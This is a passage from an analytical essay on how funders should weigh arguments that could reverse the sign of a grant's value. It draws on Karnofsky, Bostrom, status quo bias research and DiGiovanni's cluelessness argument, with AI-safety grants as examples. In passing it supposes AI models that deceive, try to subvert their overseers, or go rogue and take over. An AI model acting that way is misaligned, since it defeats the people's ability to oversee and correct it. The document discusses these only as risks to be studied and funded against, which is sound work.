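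Most cluster thinkers would ignore this argument and set up the mailing list. They would probably lose little, since any effect on AI is tiny even if Bostrom is right about its sign. The argument matters much more to a donor deciding whether to pay for faster computers for AI researchers. Universities, governments and most scientists would regard the grant as plainly good, and the one argument against it depends on a contested view about when AI should arrive. If that view is correct, a donor who limits the argument's weight and makes the grant commits an error of commission, which cluster thinking is supposed to prevent.

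### Conformity and the pull of the present

Karnofsky concedes much of the second complaint in the GiveWell post. He writes that regression to normality can encourage people to conform to "highly problematic beliefs". He often feels that effective altruists regress to normality too little, but he believes that most people do it far too much. This makes it hard to recommend cluster thinking to everyone, because it would give people who already dismiss unfamiliar ideas another reason to do so.

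He also admits that he was slow to accept several ideas he now considers extremely important. These include the idea that aid does more good in developing countries than in rich ones, the potential gains from letting workers move between countries, and some effective altruists' views about which global catastrophes are most worrying. Each at first seemed to him to rest on a naive chain of logic, but he later learnt that people had researched it more thoroughly than he had thought.

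These cases suggest that a weight limit can favour convention even when nobody intends it to. Karnofsky had to judge how robust each idea was before he knew how much work lay behind it. People usually know less about the research behind an unfamiliar idea than behind a familiar one, so they are likely to underestimate the unfamiliar idea more often. Karnofsky changed his mind in all three cases, which shows that cluster thinkers can correct this mistake. But he could only list ideas he later accepted, so the list omits any good ideas he was still wrongly rejecting, as well as the bad ones he was right to reject.

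Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) tested the preference for existing arrangements directly in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, using a questionnaire given to 486 students. One question asked students to imagine they had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose between a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some students saw a neutral version that mentioned no existing investment. Others read that a significant part of the money was already in one of the four options, and that the taxes and fees for switching would be insignificant. In the neutral version, 32% of students chose municipal bonds. That share was 47% when the bonds were the existing investment and 21% when another option was.

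Fewer than 30 students saw some of these versions, so the individual percentages are rough. Samuelson and Zeckhauser therefore combined the results from six such questions and fitted a line to them:

share as the status quo = 0.177 + 0.83 × share in the neutral version

If two options would each get 50% of the vote when neither is presented as the existing one, the existing option gets about 59% when it is identified. If four options would each get 25%, it gets 38.5%. Existing arrangements also influenced decisions about amounts. Students dividing scarce water between a town and farmers gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if he had given it 300,000. The evidence was weaker when the students had made the earlier choice themselves. When they leased aircraft for an airline in two successive years, only two of the four versions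 of the exercise showed a significant bias towards the first year's decision.

The questionnaire involved no real money, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at the health plans of Harvard employees. Among those aged 32 to 41, 33% of employees who had first enrolled before 1980 chose the long-established Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, compared with 12.4% of those who had joined a plan in 1985 or 1986. Only about 3% of employees switched plans each year. Some of the longer-serving employees may have stayed to keep their doctor, which would not be a bias.

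Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions in two experiments, with 311 and then 316 Americans recruited online. They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting data. They found good support for the bias in questions about a safety budget, the inherited money and a choice between college jobs, but little or none in a question about the colour of a new car. They calculated that the original experiment had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects as large as those it reported, so their successful replications add a good deal to the evidence.

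The exception may indicate what causes the effect. Changing the colour of a car on order is very easy and has a predictable result, whereas changing jobs means moving house and risking a worse workplace. Xiao and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed such drawbacks even when the question did not mention them. If so, some apparent status quo bias is sensible caution.

None of these experiments compared cluster thinkers with sequence thinkers. A sequence thinker can have the same bias, for instance by giving any plan that would change things too low a chance of success, but she writes that probability down, so others can challenge it. The bias may shape a cluster thinker's own intuition, the experts' opinions and the public's, and she may mistake the result for agreement between three independent perspectives.

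### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse overall then considers changing it in the opposite direction. If they think that would also make things worse, they are claiming that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it, and they need to explain why. If they can't, there is reason to suspect the bias. The reasoning is that a quantity can take many values and usually only a few of them are better than their neighbours, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were among them.

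Their example is a safe treatment that would make people more intelligent. Some ethicists think the results would be bad, perhaps because people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Hardly any of them would want to make people less intelligent, so they have to explain why the present level is about right.

The pace of AI development could also go up or down. Suppose a legislator opposes slowing AI because it would delay new medicines and let less careful countries catch up. If she would like AI to develop faster, she passes the test, whatever one thinks of her reasons. If she also opposes speeding it up, because researchers need time to make it safe, she is claiming that the present pace is close to the best one. That would be a surprising coincidence, since the pace depends on investment, the supply of chips and competition between companies, and nobody chose it by balancing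 medicine against safety. Bostrom passes the test from the other side. In the slides for his 2014 talk, he tentatively answers "No" to whether we should want more progress in AI and in computer hardware.

The legislator could still have a good explanation. Bostrom and Ord discuss several kinds, including the argument that evolution has already found the best level, which might hold for the size of the human heart relative to the body. The nearest equivalent for AI would be that competition has found the best pace. But companies compete for customers and investors, and the pace that wins them need not be the safest.

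Transition costs are a better explanation. Few people doubt that the metric system is superior, but it is unclear whether the United States should adopt it, because switching might cost more than it is worth. Similarly, the legislator could believe that a slower pace would be better and still oppose a slowdown, because countries would have to negotiate it, inspect one another's data centres and punish cheating. Risk is another possible explanation, but she would have to show that the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains, since an uncertain change can also turn out better than expected.

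Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, to take such costs and risks into account. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent treatment would exactly offset the damage. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone will become more intelligent than they were at the start unless someone intervenes. Almost nobody would put the poison back. If the higher level of intelligence is acceptable then, it is hard to see why reaching it by treating people now would be bad.

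In a similar case for AI, a discovery makes chips far cheaper and is about to double the pace of development. The legislator supports new rules that keep development at today's pace. Years later, the gains from cheap chips run out, and the same rules hold development below today's pace. If she would keep them, she has some reason to support rules that slow development now. This inference is weaker than in the poison case, because governments would already have paid to negotiate the rules and build the inspection system, so keeping them would cost less than introducing them now. AI would also be more advanced by then, and a pace that was too slow for one stage might suit another.

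The status quo can also be unclear. Bostrom and Ord distinguish between the present level of something and what will happen if nobody intervenes. In AI these are very different, because leaving developers alone leads to rapid change. Status quo bias could therefore affect either someone who wants to preserve the present level of AI by halting development or someone who opposes a halt because they want to leave the present process alone.

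The test is also less informative about large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. It needs a quantity that can move in two directions. A funder can ask whether a campaign should have a bigger or smaller budget, but leaking a particular document has no obvious opposite. The test also doesn't detect conformity to a group that wants change. If an AI safety researcher wants development to slow down only because all her colleagues do, she passes as easily as Bostrom does.

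A cluster thinker can use the reversal test without giving up cluster thinking. If most of her perspectives count against both a faster and a slower pace, she can check whether they include a reason to favour the present one. She can sometimes correct status quo bias this way, but she has to examine the reasons for each perspective's conclusion as well as weigh the conclusions.

### A long list of reasons

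Helen Toner, who later served on OpenAI's board, raised a different problem in her comment on the GiveWell post. Karnofsky had written that intelligent cluster thinkers sometimes give a single unconvincing reason for a belief. He suspected that they were relying on many perspectives, could not list them all, and mentioned one of the weightier ones. Toner liked the point but thought it looked very similar to rationalisation, in which someone who loses one argument produces another, even if it had little to do with their original belief. She asked how to tell the two apart, in oneself and in others.

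Karnofsky answered that it is often hard, and that he errs in both directions. He usually needs a lot of thought and information to decide, and gives the person's view intermediate weight in the meantime. He also wanted sequence thinkers to be slower to dismiss people who can't explain themselves, especially if there are other reasons to think them credible. This advice is reasonable for judging a stranger with a good record, but less useful to a funder who wants to know whether she is fooling herself, because she may be less likely than anyone else to doubt her own credibility.

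Beckstead was at least as worried about his own rationalising as about other people's. If he has ten arguments for a view and someone refutes one, he can say that he still has nine. Few critics will bother to refute several at once, so he may never have to change his mind. A long list of perspectives can protect any conclusion this way, but especially a conventional one, because other people have already supplied most of the reasons. A foundation that has always declined to fund public campaigns could cite their cost, their poor record, the risk of a backlash and the doubts of experts. If a new study showed that the campaigns had a better record than the foundation had thought, the foundation could keep declining for the other three reasons.

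Beckstead's remedy is to re-examine the remaining arguments whenever one of them is seriously weakened. The foundation would have to check whether the experts had based their doubts on the same poor record. If they had, it has lost two reasons instead of one. Karnofsky agreed that rationalisation is a danger, but thought that sequence thinkers can rationalise too. According to the post, someone who has to guess the important numbers can often reach whatever conclusion they like. Still, he granted that sequence thinking has the advantage of being more transparent, which may help to prevent rationalisation if people seek out criticism.

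## The view that single arguments should guide inquiry and many perspectives should decide

In the GiveWell post, Karnofsky writes that he uses sequence thinking to find ideas, discuss them and work out what they imply, and cluster thinking to make the final choice between options. He suspects that sequence thinking is in shorter supply than cluster thinking. On this view, a funder can follow a strange argument as far as it goes without committing to act on it. She bases her decision on it only if it has become much more robust along the way.

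Karnofsky divides the work this way mainly because sequence thinking helps people learn. In his experience, people who rely on it ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject but eventually understand it deeply, while cluster thinkers have reasonable beliefs from the start and improve less with study. An explicit chain of causes also gives other people something definite to criticise. He thinks GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life have probably been more useful for clarifying its staff's views and raising new questions than for ranking charities.

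Inquiry affects the final choice by changing how robust an argument is, and therefore how much weight it can be given. Karnofsky's example is the argument that donations do more good in poor countries, where people need more and help costs less. He took it more seriously after learning that sceptical estimates of the cost of saving a life were still impressive, that people he respected mostly agreed, and that aid agencies were behind the eradication of smallpox. These findings made the conclusion less likely to be overturned by further study, although none of them answered a particular objection.

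Bostrom describes a similar division of labour in chess. Nobody can calculate every line to the end of the game, so a player looks perhaps six moves ahead and then judges the position by rough signs, such as who has more pieces and whose king is safer. For people trying to improve the long-term future, he tentatively suggests using more wisdom, more international cooperation, and faster progress in safe technologies than in dangerous ones as signs. Chess players know from many finished games that their signs are associated with winning. We have no comparable record of long-term outcomes for AI, so judgements based on Bostrom's signs deserve less trust.

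### Bets on ideas that are probably wrong

Karnofsky sometimes departs from this division and acts on a new idea even though cluster thinking counts against it. He believes that most new ideas are flawed but many contain an important insight. Acting quietly on such an idea may do more harm than good, but promoting it can be worthwhile if that leads people to test and improve it. He therefore requires that a bet on a new idea help people test and refine it, help it gain influence, and not get in the way of better bets on other new ideas. A large funder can make several of these bets at once, even if their assumptions contradict one another.

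His example is GiveWell's earliest recommendations, which relied on primitive methods and over-optimistic estimates. Donors who followed them did less direct good than they thought, but those who credited GiveWell also brought attention to an organisation that was improving quickly.

Those donors overestimated a benefit, which is a milder mistake than getting its sign wrong. Someone who backs a harmful AI project under the same rule could help a bad idea gain influence before anyone finds the flaw. It would be safer to require the testing before making AI grants.

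### When perspectives disagree sharply

In their comments on the post, Cotton-Barratt and Beckstead added a step before the final choice. If two perspectives give very different answers, they would find out why. Cotton-Barratt compared this to checking a calculation whose result looks wrong. Beckstead thought a disagreement often means there is something important to learn about one of the perspectives, or about how to apply it.

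A numerical example of Beckstead's illustrates the danger of simply averaging. One model puts the value of a bet at 1,000, with a standard deviation of 10, and another puts it at 10,000, with a standard deviation of 100. Karnofsky's technical supplement included a formula that gives each estimate less weight the more uncertain it is:

(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) ÷ (1/10² + 1/100²) ≈ 1,089

This figure of 1,089 is about 9 standard deviations from the first estimate and 89 from the second, so a funder who acted on it would be relying on a number that both models practically rule out. Karnofsky defended the result by arguing that the first model is much more confident. Cotton-Barratt argued that when two models are similarly confident but give radically different estimates, one of them is badly wrong and the truth is probably not in between. His argument seems to fit this case, because each model's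 uncertainty is only 1% of its own estimate.

Re-examining perspectives can also go wrong. Cotton-Barratt warned against taking much comfort from agreement between models if one had to adjust the models to make them agree. Karnofsky agreed that re-examination was useful, but observed that people often respond to disagreement by discarding the outlier, which has much the same effect as a weight limit. That would be a mistake if the outlier were the only perspective to include the decisive fact.

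### Advice for people who expect more reversals

Bostrom admitted that he had no clear answer for people who suspect that crucial considerations remain undiscovered. He recommended paying for more analysis, avoiding hasty, irrevocable acts, and changing course by less than a new argument suggests. He also wanted to improve civilisation's capacity to deliberate, and to focus more on whether people will use their powers wisely than on how much power they have. He thought people whose reasoning about the distant future keeps reversing might give more weight to nearer aims in the meantime.

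For moral uncertainty, he suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and doing whatever the delegates would agree on. This resembles cluster thinking in that no theory automatically prevails just because the stakes would be highest if it were true.

In *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky gives similar advice about AI. He thinks it is often unclear which actions help and which do harm, so he tells readers to take whatever robustly good actions they can and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act later. They might, for example, learn about the AI industry or move into a more relevant career.

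### One grant from start to finish

A funder who follows all these suggestions works out the new argument in full, changes her estimate by only part of what it implies, and holds off on anything irreversible. She then investigates the points where her perspectives disagree, looks for better options, and weighs the perspectives again before choosing.

Suppose she is about to give $3 million over three years to an interpretability team, which builds tools for inspecting the inner workings of AI models. She thinks the tools have a 1 in 100 chance of catching a dangerous model that other checks would miss. If catching one would do 1,000 units of good, the expected benefit is 10 units.

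She then comes across an argument that could reverse her conclusion. Maharaj (2025), in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, warns that bad actors could use the results of interpretability research to improve their systems. The funder thinks ordinary developers might do the same. If there is a 20% chance that the tools will help developers build dangerous systems sooner, and that would do 80 units of harm, the expected harm is 16 units and the value of the grant falls from +10 to −6.

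Following Bostrom, she changes her estimate by less than that. If she accepts half of the change, the value falls by 8, to +2, and the grant still looks good. If she accepts three-quarters, it falls by 12, to −2. Bostrom does not say how far to move, and here that determines the sign of the estimate. But she can at least see that she should not commit to a three-year contract yet.

Her other perspectives still favour the grant. The team has a good record, and every safety researcher she consulted supported it. When she asks these researchers why, she learns that they had considered only whether the tools would detect deception, not who else might use them, so their support is little evidence about the possible harm. She spends six weeks asking engineers at AI companies which tools they would use, and checking whether developers have used the team's earlier work to make their models more capable.

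Suppose she learns that one of the three planned tools, which diagnoses why models fail at difficult tasks, would be very useful for that purpose. The other two look for signs of deception, and the engineers see little commercial use for them. She can now offer $300,000 for six months' work on those two, if the team shows its results to outside reviewers before publishing. She also writes down what would make her stop, such as evidence that the tools speed up the development of more powerful models.

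The team's record and the researchers' support favour this smaller grant, and the argument about harm is now much weaker. The grant also meets Karnofsky's conditions if no better project needs the money. But if the engineers had wanted all three tools and the team had insisted on publishing everything, the argument about harm would have been much more robust, and she should probably have refused.

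Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, did something similar in 2016. It considered a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit doing highly theoretical work on AI risk. One employee spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed some of its work. They were mostly unimpressed. The grantmaker decided against $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead, partly because it was unsure of its own assessment. It expected to end its support within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. But it soon increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017).

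MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If that prediction was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence, despite the work that went into them. A funder should therefore ask, before starting an investigation, whether its result would differ if the argument were false.

### Whether inquiry can overturn a decision

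Inquiry may be pointless if the final stage always limits how much its findings can count. Under Karnofsky's weight limit, a very uncertain argument can never settle the matter, and some arguments stay uncertain however long people study them. The funder can ask engineers which tools they would use, but she can't run an experiment to learn whether getting advanced AI a month earlier would be disastrous. If the reversal depends on that question, she may investigate for a year and still give the argument too little weight to change her decision.

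Karnofsky's change of mind about AI risk suggests that inquiry can make a difference. He summarises it in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and describes it fully in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He first heard the argument in 2007 and could see its basic logic. But few people with relevant expertise endorsed it, so he assumed that experts had strong counterarguments.

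His organisation began a modest investigation in January 2014. He was coming to think that many AI researchers were uninterested in the question but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. Critics of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year, did not produce the counterarguments he had expected. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that his guess had been wrong, and by 2016 he considered AI risk an outstanding cause for philanthropy.

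He had thought the book made much the same argument as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. His interpretation of the experts' silence changed most, because he now believed that no existing field had the relevant expertise. An uncertain argument can therefore win under a weight limit if the opposing perspectives are weaker than they looked. But this helps only when those perspectives really are weak. If competent experts had studied the question and reached the wrong answer, he might never have changed his mind.

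Most of the delay came before the investigation. Karnofsky discussed AI risk with its proponents and wrote a long critique in 2012, but the formal inquiry came seven years after he first heard the argument. The lack of expert support had influenced what he thought worth investigating, although he says cluster thinking belongs at the end of an inquiry. He has since resolved to spend more time on arguments that seem important but "wacky", and to require less proof that people are ignoring them rather than rejecting them for good reasons. He still won't bet on ideas he has barely investigated. He also acknowledges that his new views may be as flawed as the old ones, so his story is better evidence that inquiry can change a decision than that it improves one.

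### Delay and irreversible choices

Whether to wait depends on how much an investigation can reveal and how quickly the opportunity shrinks. Suppose a grant has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 12 units of harm. Funding it immediately is worth 6 minus 4.8, or 1.2 units. If an investigation would identify the sign correctly 70% of the time, a funder who followed its result would make a good grant in 42% of cases and a harmful one in 12%. That is worth 4.2 minus 1.44, or about 2.8 units, so she should investigate unless the delay would shrink the grant's effects by more than about 57%. But if the investigation would be right only 55% of the time, following its result is worth about 1.1 units, and she should fund the grant immediately. Anyone who thinks that people can judge the sign of AI work only slightly better than chance should therefore expect little from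 waiting.

Delay can easily be that harmful in AI. Companies release new models every few months, and a tool designed for one generation may not work on the next. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* describes a grant that went from proposal to approval in three days. The organisation, which Karnofsky once ran, does not require consensus, because it believes that compromise between many perspectives tends to filter out unusual ideas. Rather than letting many perspectives decide, it often defers to the staff who know a cause best, and it wants the worst plausible outcome to be acceptable.

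Specialists can decide in three days partly because they have already spent years learning about their field. The interpretability funder could also do some of her inquiry before any team applies for money, by finding out which kinds of tools help developers. She could then check familiar objections much more quickly, though she would still be unprepared for one that nobody had thought of.

Even her six-month grant is only partly reversible. She can stop paying the team, but she can't withdraw a published tool or make researchers forget what they have learned. Open Philanthropy had a similar worry about MIRI. It thought the way MIRI talked about AI risk had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem. Ending a grant would not have reversed that effect. Refusing the grant can be just as hard to undo, because the interpretability team might break up and its members might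 take jobs building more powerful models.

Following Bostrom's advice to avoid irrevocable acts therefore requires the funder to compare what each choice would rule out, not simply to do nothing. For example, if the team keeps a tool private now, it can still publish it next year, but it can't make a published tool private again. That is a reason to wait when it's unclear whether publishing would do more good than harm, although nobody outside the team can use the tool to catch a dangerous model while it stays private.

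## The view that no weighing of perspectives settles the sign

Advice to investigate before acting assumes that a funder could eventually learn whether a grant does more good than harm. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, doubts that anyone can learn this about any action, if the question covers all its consequences for everyone who will ever live. Anthony DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale. His essay belongs to a series on unawareness, and the argument of the series has three premises:

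1. To prefer one action to another because of its total consequences, a person needs some reason to expect those consequences to be better. It isn't enough that the action seems good.
2. If she understands the consequences too crudely, she has no more reason to expect one action to turn out better than to expect the opposite.
3. Everyone understands the total consequences of their real choices that crudely.

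Someone who cares only about the total therefore has no reason, on balance, to prefer funding the $8 million campaign to leaving it unfunded, or the reverse. DiGiovanni thinks she should suspend judgement about which option is better, rather than conclude that they are equally good.

Earlier philosophers raised a similar worry. In a 2016 paper on cluelessness, Hilary Greaves argued that the chance effects of trivial acts cancel out. Helping someone across a road might change who is born and so lead to a tyrant, but it might just as easily prevent one. She was more troubled by cases with real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, such as the effects of saving lives on population growth. Andreas Mogensen, in a paper on "maximal cluelessness", argued that someone who cares about the distant future may therefore be unable to tell whether a charity that distributes malaria nets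 does more good than one that grants the wishes of sick children. DiGiovanni adds that many of the effects that matter have not occurred to anyone.

### Many probabilities in place of one

People can be partly unaware of a possibility even when they have a name for it. "A misaligned superintelligence takes over" covers both a future in which the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe. DiGiovanni calls this *coarse awareness*. He groups the possibilities that nobody has named into a "catch-all".

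An ordinary expected value calculation needs one probability for each outcome. DiGiovanni thinks the evidence about such crude categories does not favour any one set of probabilities, so he keeps every probability distribution that seems no more arbitrary than the others. He then calculates the expected value of each action under each distribution. One action is better than another only if it has the higher value under all of them. If the ranking differs between distributions, the actions are incomparable.

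Suppose a funder is considering a grant for AI control, which means techniques for using AI systems safely even if they try to subvert their overseers. She can picture two results. The techniques might catch a dangerous model, which would do 10 units of good, or they might make a company complacent, which would do 15 units of harm. One distribution gives the good result 80% and the bad one 20%, and another reverses the figures:

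0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = +5

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 15 = −10

If she has no grounds for preferring either distribution, the grant is incomparable with doing nothing, which is worth zero. If her evidence were good enough to put the chance of the good result between 70% and 80%, the grant would be worth between +2.5 and +5, and she should make it.

If she averages the two answers, the sign of the result depends on how much she trusts each distribution. With equal weights the average is −2.5, but if she trusts the favourable distribution three times as much as the other, it is +1.25. She has no better grounds for choosing these weights than she had for choosing the original probabilities.

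Incomparability also differs from a tie. If the grant and doing nothing were exactly equal, any small improvement to the grant would make it better. Here, adding one unit of certain benefit changes the values to +6 and −9, so the grant's value is still positive under one distribution and negative under the other.

On this view, a funder can mistakenly think she knows an action's sign when it has no definite sign in expectation. This is neither an error of commission nor an error of omission, because both require a definite sign. Even finding an action with a definite sign may not help her choose. Suppose another project is worth +1 under both distributions. She should prefer it to doing nothing, but she has no reason to prefer it to the control grant, which is worth more under one distribution and less under the other.

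### How the sign of AI control work can flip

DiGiovanni applies the method to AI control using four possible futures. In the first three, the group that permanently locks in its values and starts colonising space is, respectively, rogue AIs, fairly benevolent humans and fairly malevolent humans. The fourth covers all other outcomes. To calculate the value of AI control work, DiGiovanni multiplies the change it makes to each future's probability by that future's value, then adds the results.

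In one version, control work lowers the probability of the rogue future by 2 percentage points. It raises the benevolent future by 1 point, the malevolent one by 0.1 and everything else by 0.9. If these futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 respectively, the total is:

−0.020 × 0.7 + 0.010 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the total becomes −0.0122. DiGiovanni considers any value from 0.2 to 2 reasonable, because he doesn't know how the humans and the AIs would differ in how much they reflect or how well they cooperate before fixing their values. This is a failure of *outcome robustness*, because it is unclear whether the intended result would be an improvement.

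The work can also lack *implementation robustness*, meaning it may not bring about the intended result, or may have other effects that outweigh it. In another version, control work lowers the probability of the rogue future by 0.2 points. If all of that probability goes to the benevolent future, the work is worth +0.0010. If only a fifth of it does, and the rest goes to futures such as a great war that ends space colonisation, the work is worth −0.0003.

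DiGiovanni says that he pulled these numbers "out of thin air" because nobody could justify narrower ranges. But his conclusion depends on the ranges he guessed. He quotes Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, who doubt that any reasonable distribution would have efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. If they are right, every reasonable distribution favours those efforts, and the work is better than doing nothing. The example shows how the sign could be indeterminate, but whether it is depends on which distributions are reasonable.

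### What more perspectives can add

A cluster thinker who consults a cost-effectiveness model, several experts and the record of past campaigns may learn a good deal about how legislators will respond to a campaign. She cannot learn from them how AI laws affect a civilisation over millions of years, because nobody has seen that happen. Suppose four perspectives each put the campaign's value at +5, and all omit an effect that could be worth anything from −20 to +20. The average is +5, but the true value could be anywhere from −15 to +25. A fifth perspective with the same omission would not narrow that range.

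A weight limit can stop the omitted effect from dominating her decision once somebody thinks of it, but it doesn't show whether the effect is good or bad. Karnofsky believes that expert opinion and ordinary morality often get the sign right for effects that nobody has listed. But his evidence comes from effects that people lived to observe, and DiGiovanni sees no reason to expect accuracy about those to extend to effects in the distant future with the precision a funder would need.

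Convention has the same limitation. People could check whether the Javanese remedy for night blindness worked, but no society has been able to check how its customs affect the distant future. So a funder who declines a project because it is strange can't claim to have avoided harm overall. DiGiovanni also gives no special status to doing nothing, so his argument doesn't favour caution or the status quo.

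The argument applies only to funders who care impartially about all consequences. A funder who wants to protect people alive today from an AI disaster in the next ten years does not need to know how good a galaxy run by AIs would be. She still has to ask whether her grant would make the disaster more likely, but she can investigate that.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) describes the natural response that, if the argument is right, we have no good reason to choose any action over any other, so we may as well assume it is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that we have reasons besides total consequences, such as rules against dishonesty and virtues like compassion, and that these should then guide us. On this view, a funder could still use cluster thinking to weigh honesty, compassion and the interests of people she can foresee helping, but she could no longer defend it as a way to get the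 sign of the total consequences right.

### The pessimistic induction

DiGiovanni argues partly from history that our understanding is too crude. People who tried to do the most good have repeatedly found new considerations that reversed their conclusions, as in Bostrom's series of arguments about nanotechnology. By induction, considerations they have yet to find would probably reverse their present conclusions too. This argument is called a "pessimistic induction", after the argument in the philosophy of science that today's theories are probably false because most successful past theories turned out to be false.

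Past reversals alone do not show that the sign is indeterminate. Suppose a funder values a grant at +10 and thinks there is a 40% chance that some undiscovered consideration would change this to −10. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or +2, so she should still make the grant. If the chance were 60%, the expected value would be −2. DiGiovanni's argument also depends on the claim that nobody has good grounds for choosing 40% rather than 60%. A list of past reversals does support this claim, because it is hard to know how representative the list is.

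*AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to question DiGiovanni about the series that July. One reader asked for the clearest case of a new consideration turning people from confident that something was good to confident that it was bad. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns to make people eat less beef. Many people who care about animals supported these campaigns until they realised that people might eat chicken instead, and that producing the same amount of meat takes far more chickens than cows. He also thought the reader was asking for too much, because a new consideration can also overturn the verdict of people who are very unsure, moving them from leaning towards "good" to leaning towards "bad".

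The questioner replied that these were known risks that people had misjudged. Bostrom had named the danger of drawing attention to harmful ideas in 2011, and the questioner remembered hearing it used as an argument against MIRI in 2015. He thought he had first read about the switch from beef to chicken in a 2007 post. When he joined the effective altruism movement, people talked a lot about crucial considerations and undiscovered causes, but they had mostly stopped since. The discussions at its conferences seemed to him a more precise version of those from 2016. He acknowledged that the movement might be bad at this research, or that the next big surprise might not have arrived yet.

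DiGiovanni answered that many of these were arguably cases of coarse awareness. People knew in general terms that their work could backfire, but gave the risk too little weight because they could not picture the specific ways it would happen.

This answer broadens the induction, because almost anyone who misjudges a risk has failed to picture some detail, which means that many more past mistakes count as evidence. It also makes the induction less pessimistic, because people can often find such details by looking for them, as the funder of the interpretability team did when she asked engineers which tools they would use. The questioner's point about 2016 is also weak evidence, because it rests on one person's memory of conferences and because a movement that has stopped looking for crucial considerations will not find many.

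Another participant thought that effective altruism was too young to test the claim, and suggested looking back a thousand years. Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder while searching for eternal life, and it is hard to see how even a perfectly rational alchemist could have put a probability on modern warfare. The questioner found such historical examples less compelling than they first appear, but agreed that reversals could still happen even if there have been few recently.

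West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, explains reversals differently. He writes that he had the relevant facts all along and lacked only the computation that combined them. In the beef case, for example, most people already knew that cows are bigger than chickens and that people who give up one meat may eat another. If reversals are mostly like this, they resemble mistakes in arithmetic, and a funder can act on her current answer while she keeps checking it. But she doesn't know how many more mistakes she would find, or which way they would move her answer.

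### Replies from the 2026 competition

West wrote his essay for a competition that offered prizes for the best critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. A selection of the entries appeared in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026.

One entrant defended acting on a best guess, even when we cannot say what justifies it. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, and forecasters make useful predictions about wars and elections without a complete list of what could happen. The entrant thought that dice, geopolitics and the distant future differ only in how hard they are to predict, and saw no level of difficulty at which guessing becomes worthless. DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree. But we trust mathematicians' hunches and forecasters' probabilities because we can check many of them later, whereas nobody can check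 guesses about the total consequences of an AI grant.

The same entrant thought that unknown effects cancel out. If you can't see two piles of objects, you would be surprised to learn they weigh exactly the same, but you have no reason to expect the left one to be heavier. A question in *AMA*, posted on behalf of the AI model Claude, made a similar point with an urn of biased coins. For every coin that favours grey, the urn holds another that favours black by the same amount. DiGiovanni agreed that the probability of grey is then exactly one half.

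He doesn't think unknown considerations are balanced like the coins. People keen to act may notice more ways their plans could help, while risk-averse people may notice more ways plans could fail. These biases affect which considerations people have discovered, and nobody knows which bias is stronger overall.

Claude also asked what qualifies a distribution for the set. DiGiovanni replied that nobody has a complete standard. He advises choosing probabilities in the usual way but, whenever the choice between several distributions seems arbitrary, keeping them all. This leaves much to judgement. Someone who finds fewer choices arbitrary will keep fewer distributions, and will more often find that they all give the same sign. Two people could therefore accept DiGiovanni's method and still disagree about whether the sign of a grant is knowable.

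Another entry is a short story about where adequate understanding ends. Each station on a train line is a choice, and passengers should get off before their preferences become arbitrary. An early station is refusing to press a button that is certain to kill everyone. The next is stopping a hostile superintelligence from trying to kill everyone, which is slightly less clear because people who survived a failed attempt might be better prepared for later dangers. Persuading the American government to take nuclear extinction risk more seriously and building the AI safety community are much further along. One passenger always gets off before the realistic stations, but she admits that she doesn't know exactly where the border is.

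The border between choices whose sign can be settled and choices whose sign cannot can be real even if it is vague, just as some men are bald even though no single hair makes the difference. But DiGiovanni needs every choice that anyone actually faces to fall on the unsettled side, and general remarks about how complicated the future is do not establish that. He would have to show it for the easiest realistic cases, such as stopping a terrorist group from releasing a deadly engineered virus.

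The winning essay accepted DiGiovanni's use of sets of probabilities but argued that they still rule some actions out. Suppose grant A is worth 10 under one distribution and 0 under another, grant B is worth 0 and 10, and grant C is worth 4 under both. C is incomparable with both A and B. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 5 under both distributions, so preferring the coin toss to C is justified. This is awkward for cluster thinkers, who may choose something like C because it is acceptable from every perspective. One judge replied that being best under some distribution is weak support for an action. Continuing to work at a relatively responsible AI company could be best under one distribution and terrible under another that favours campaigning for a pause.

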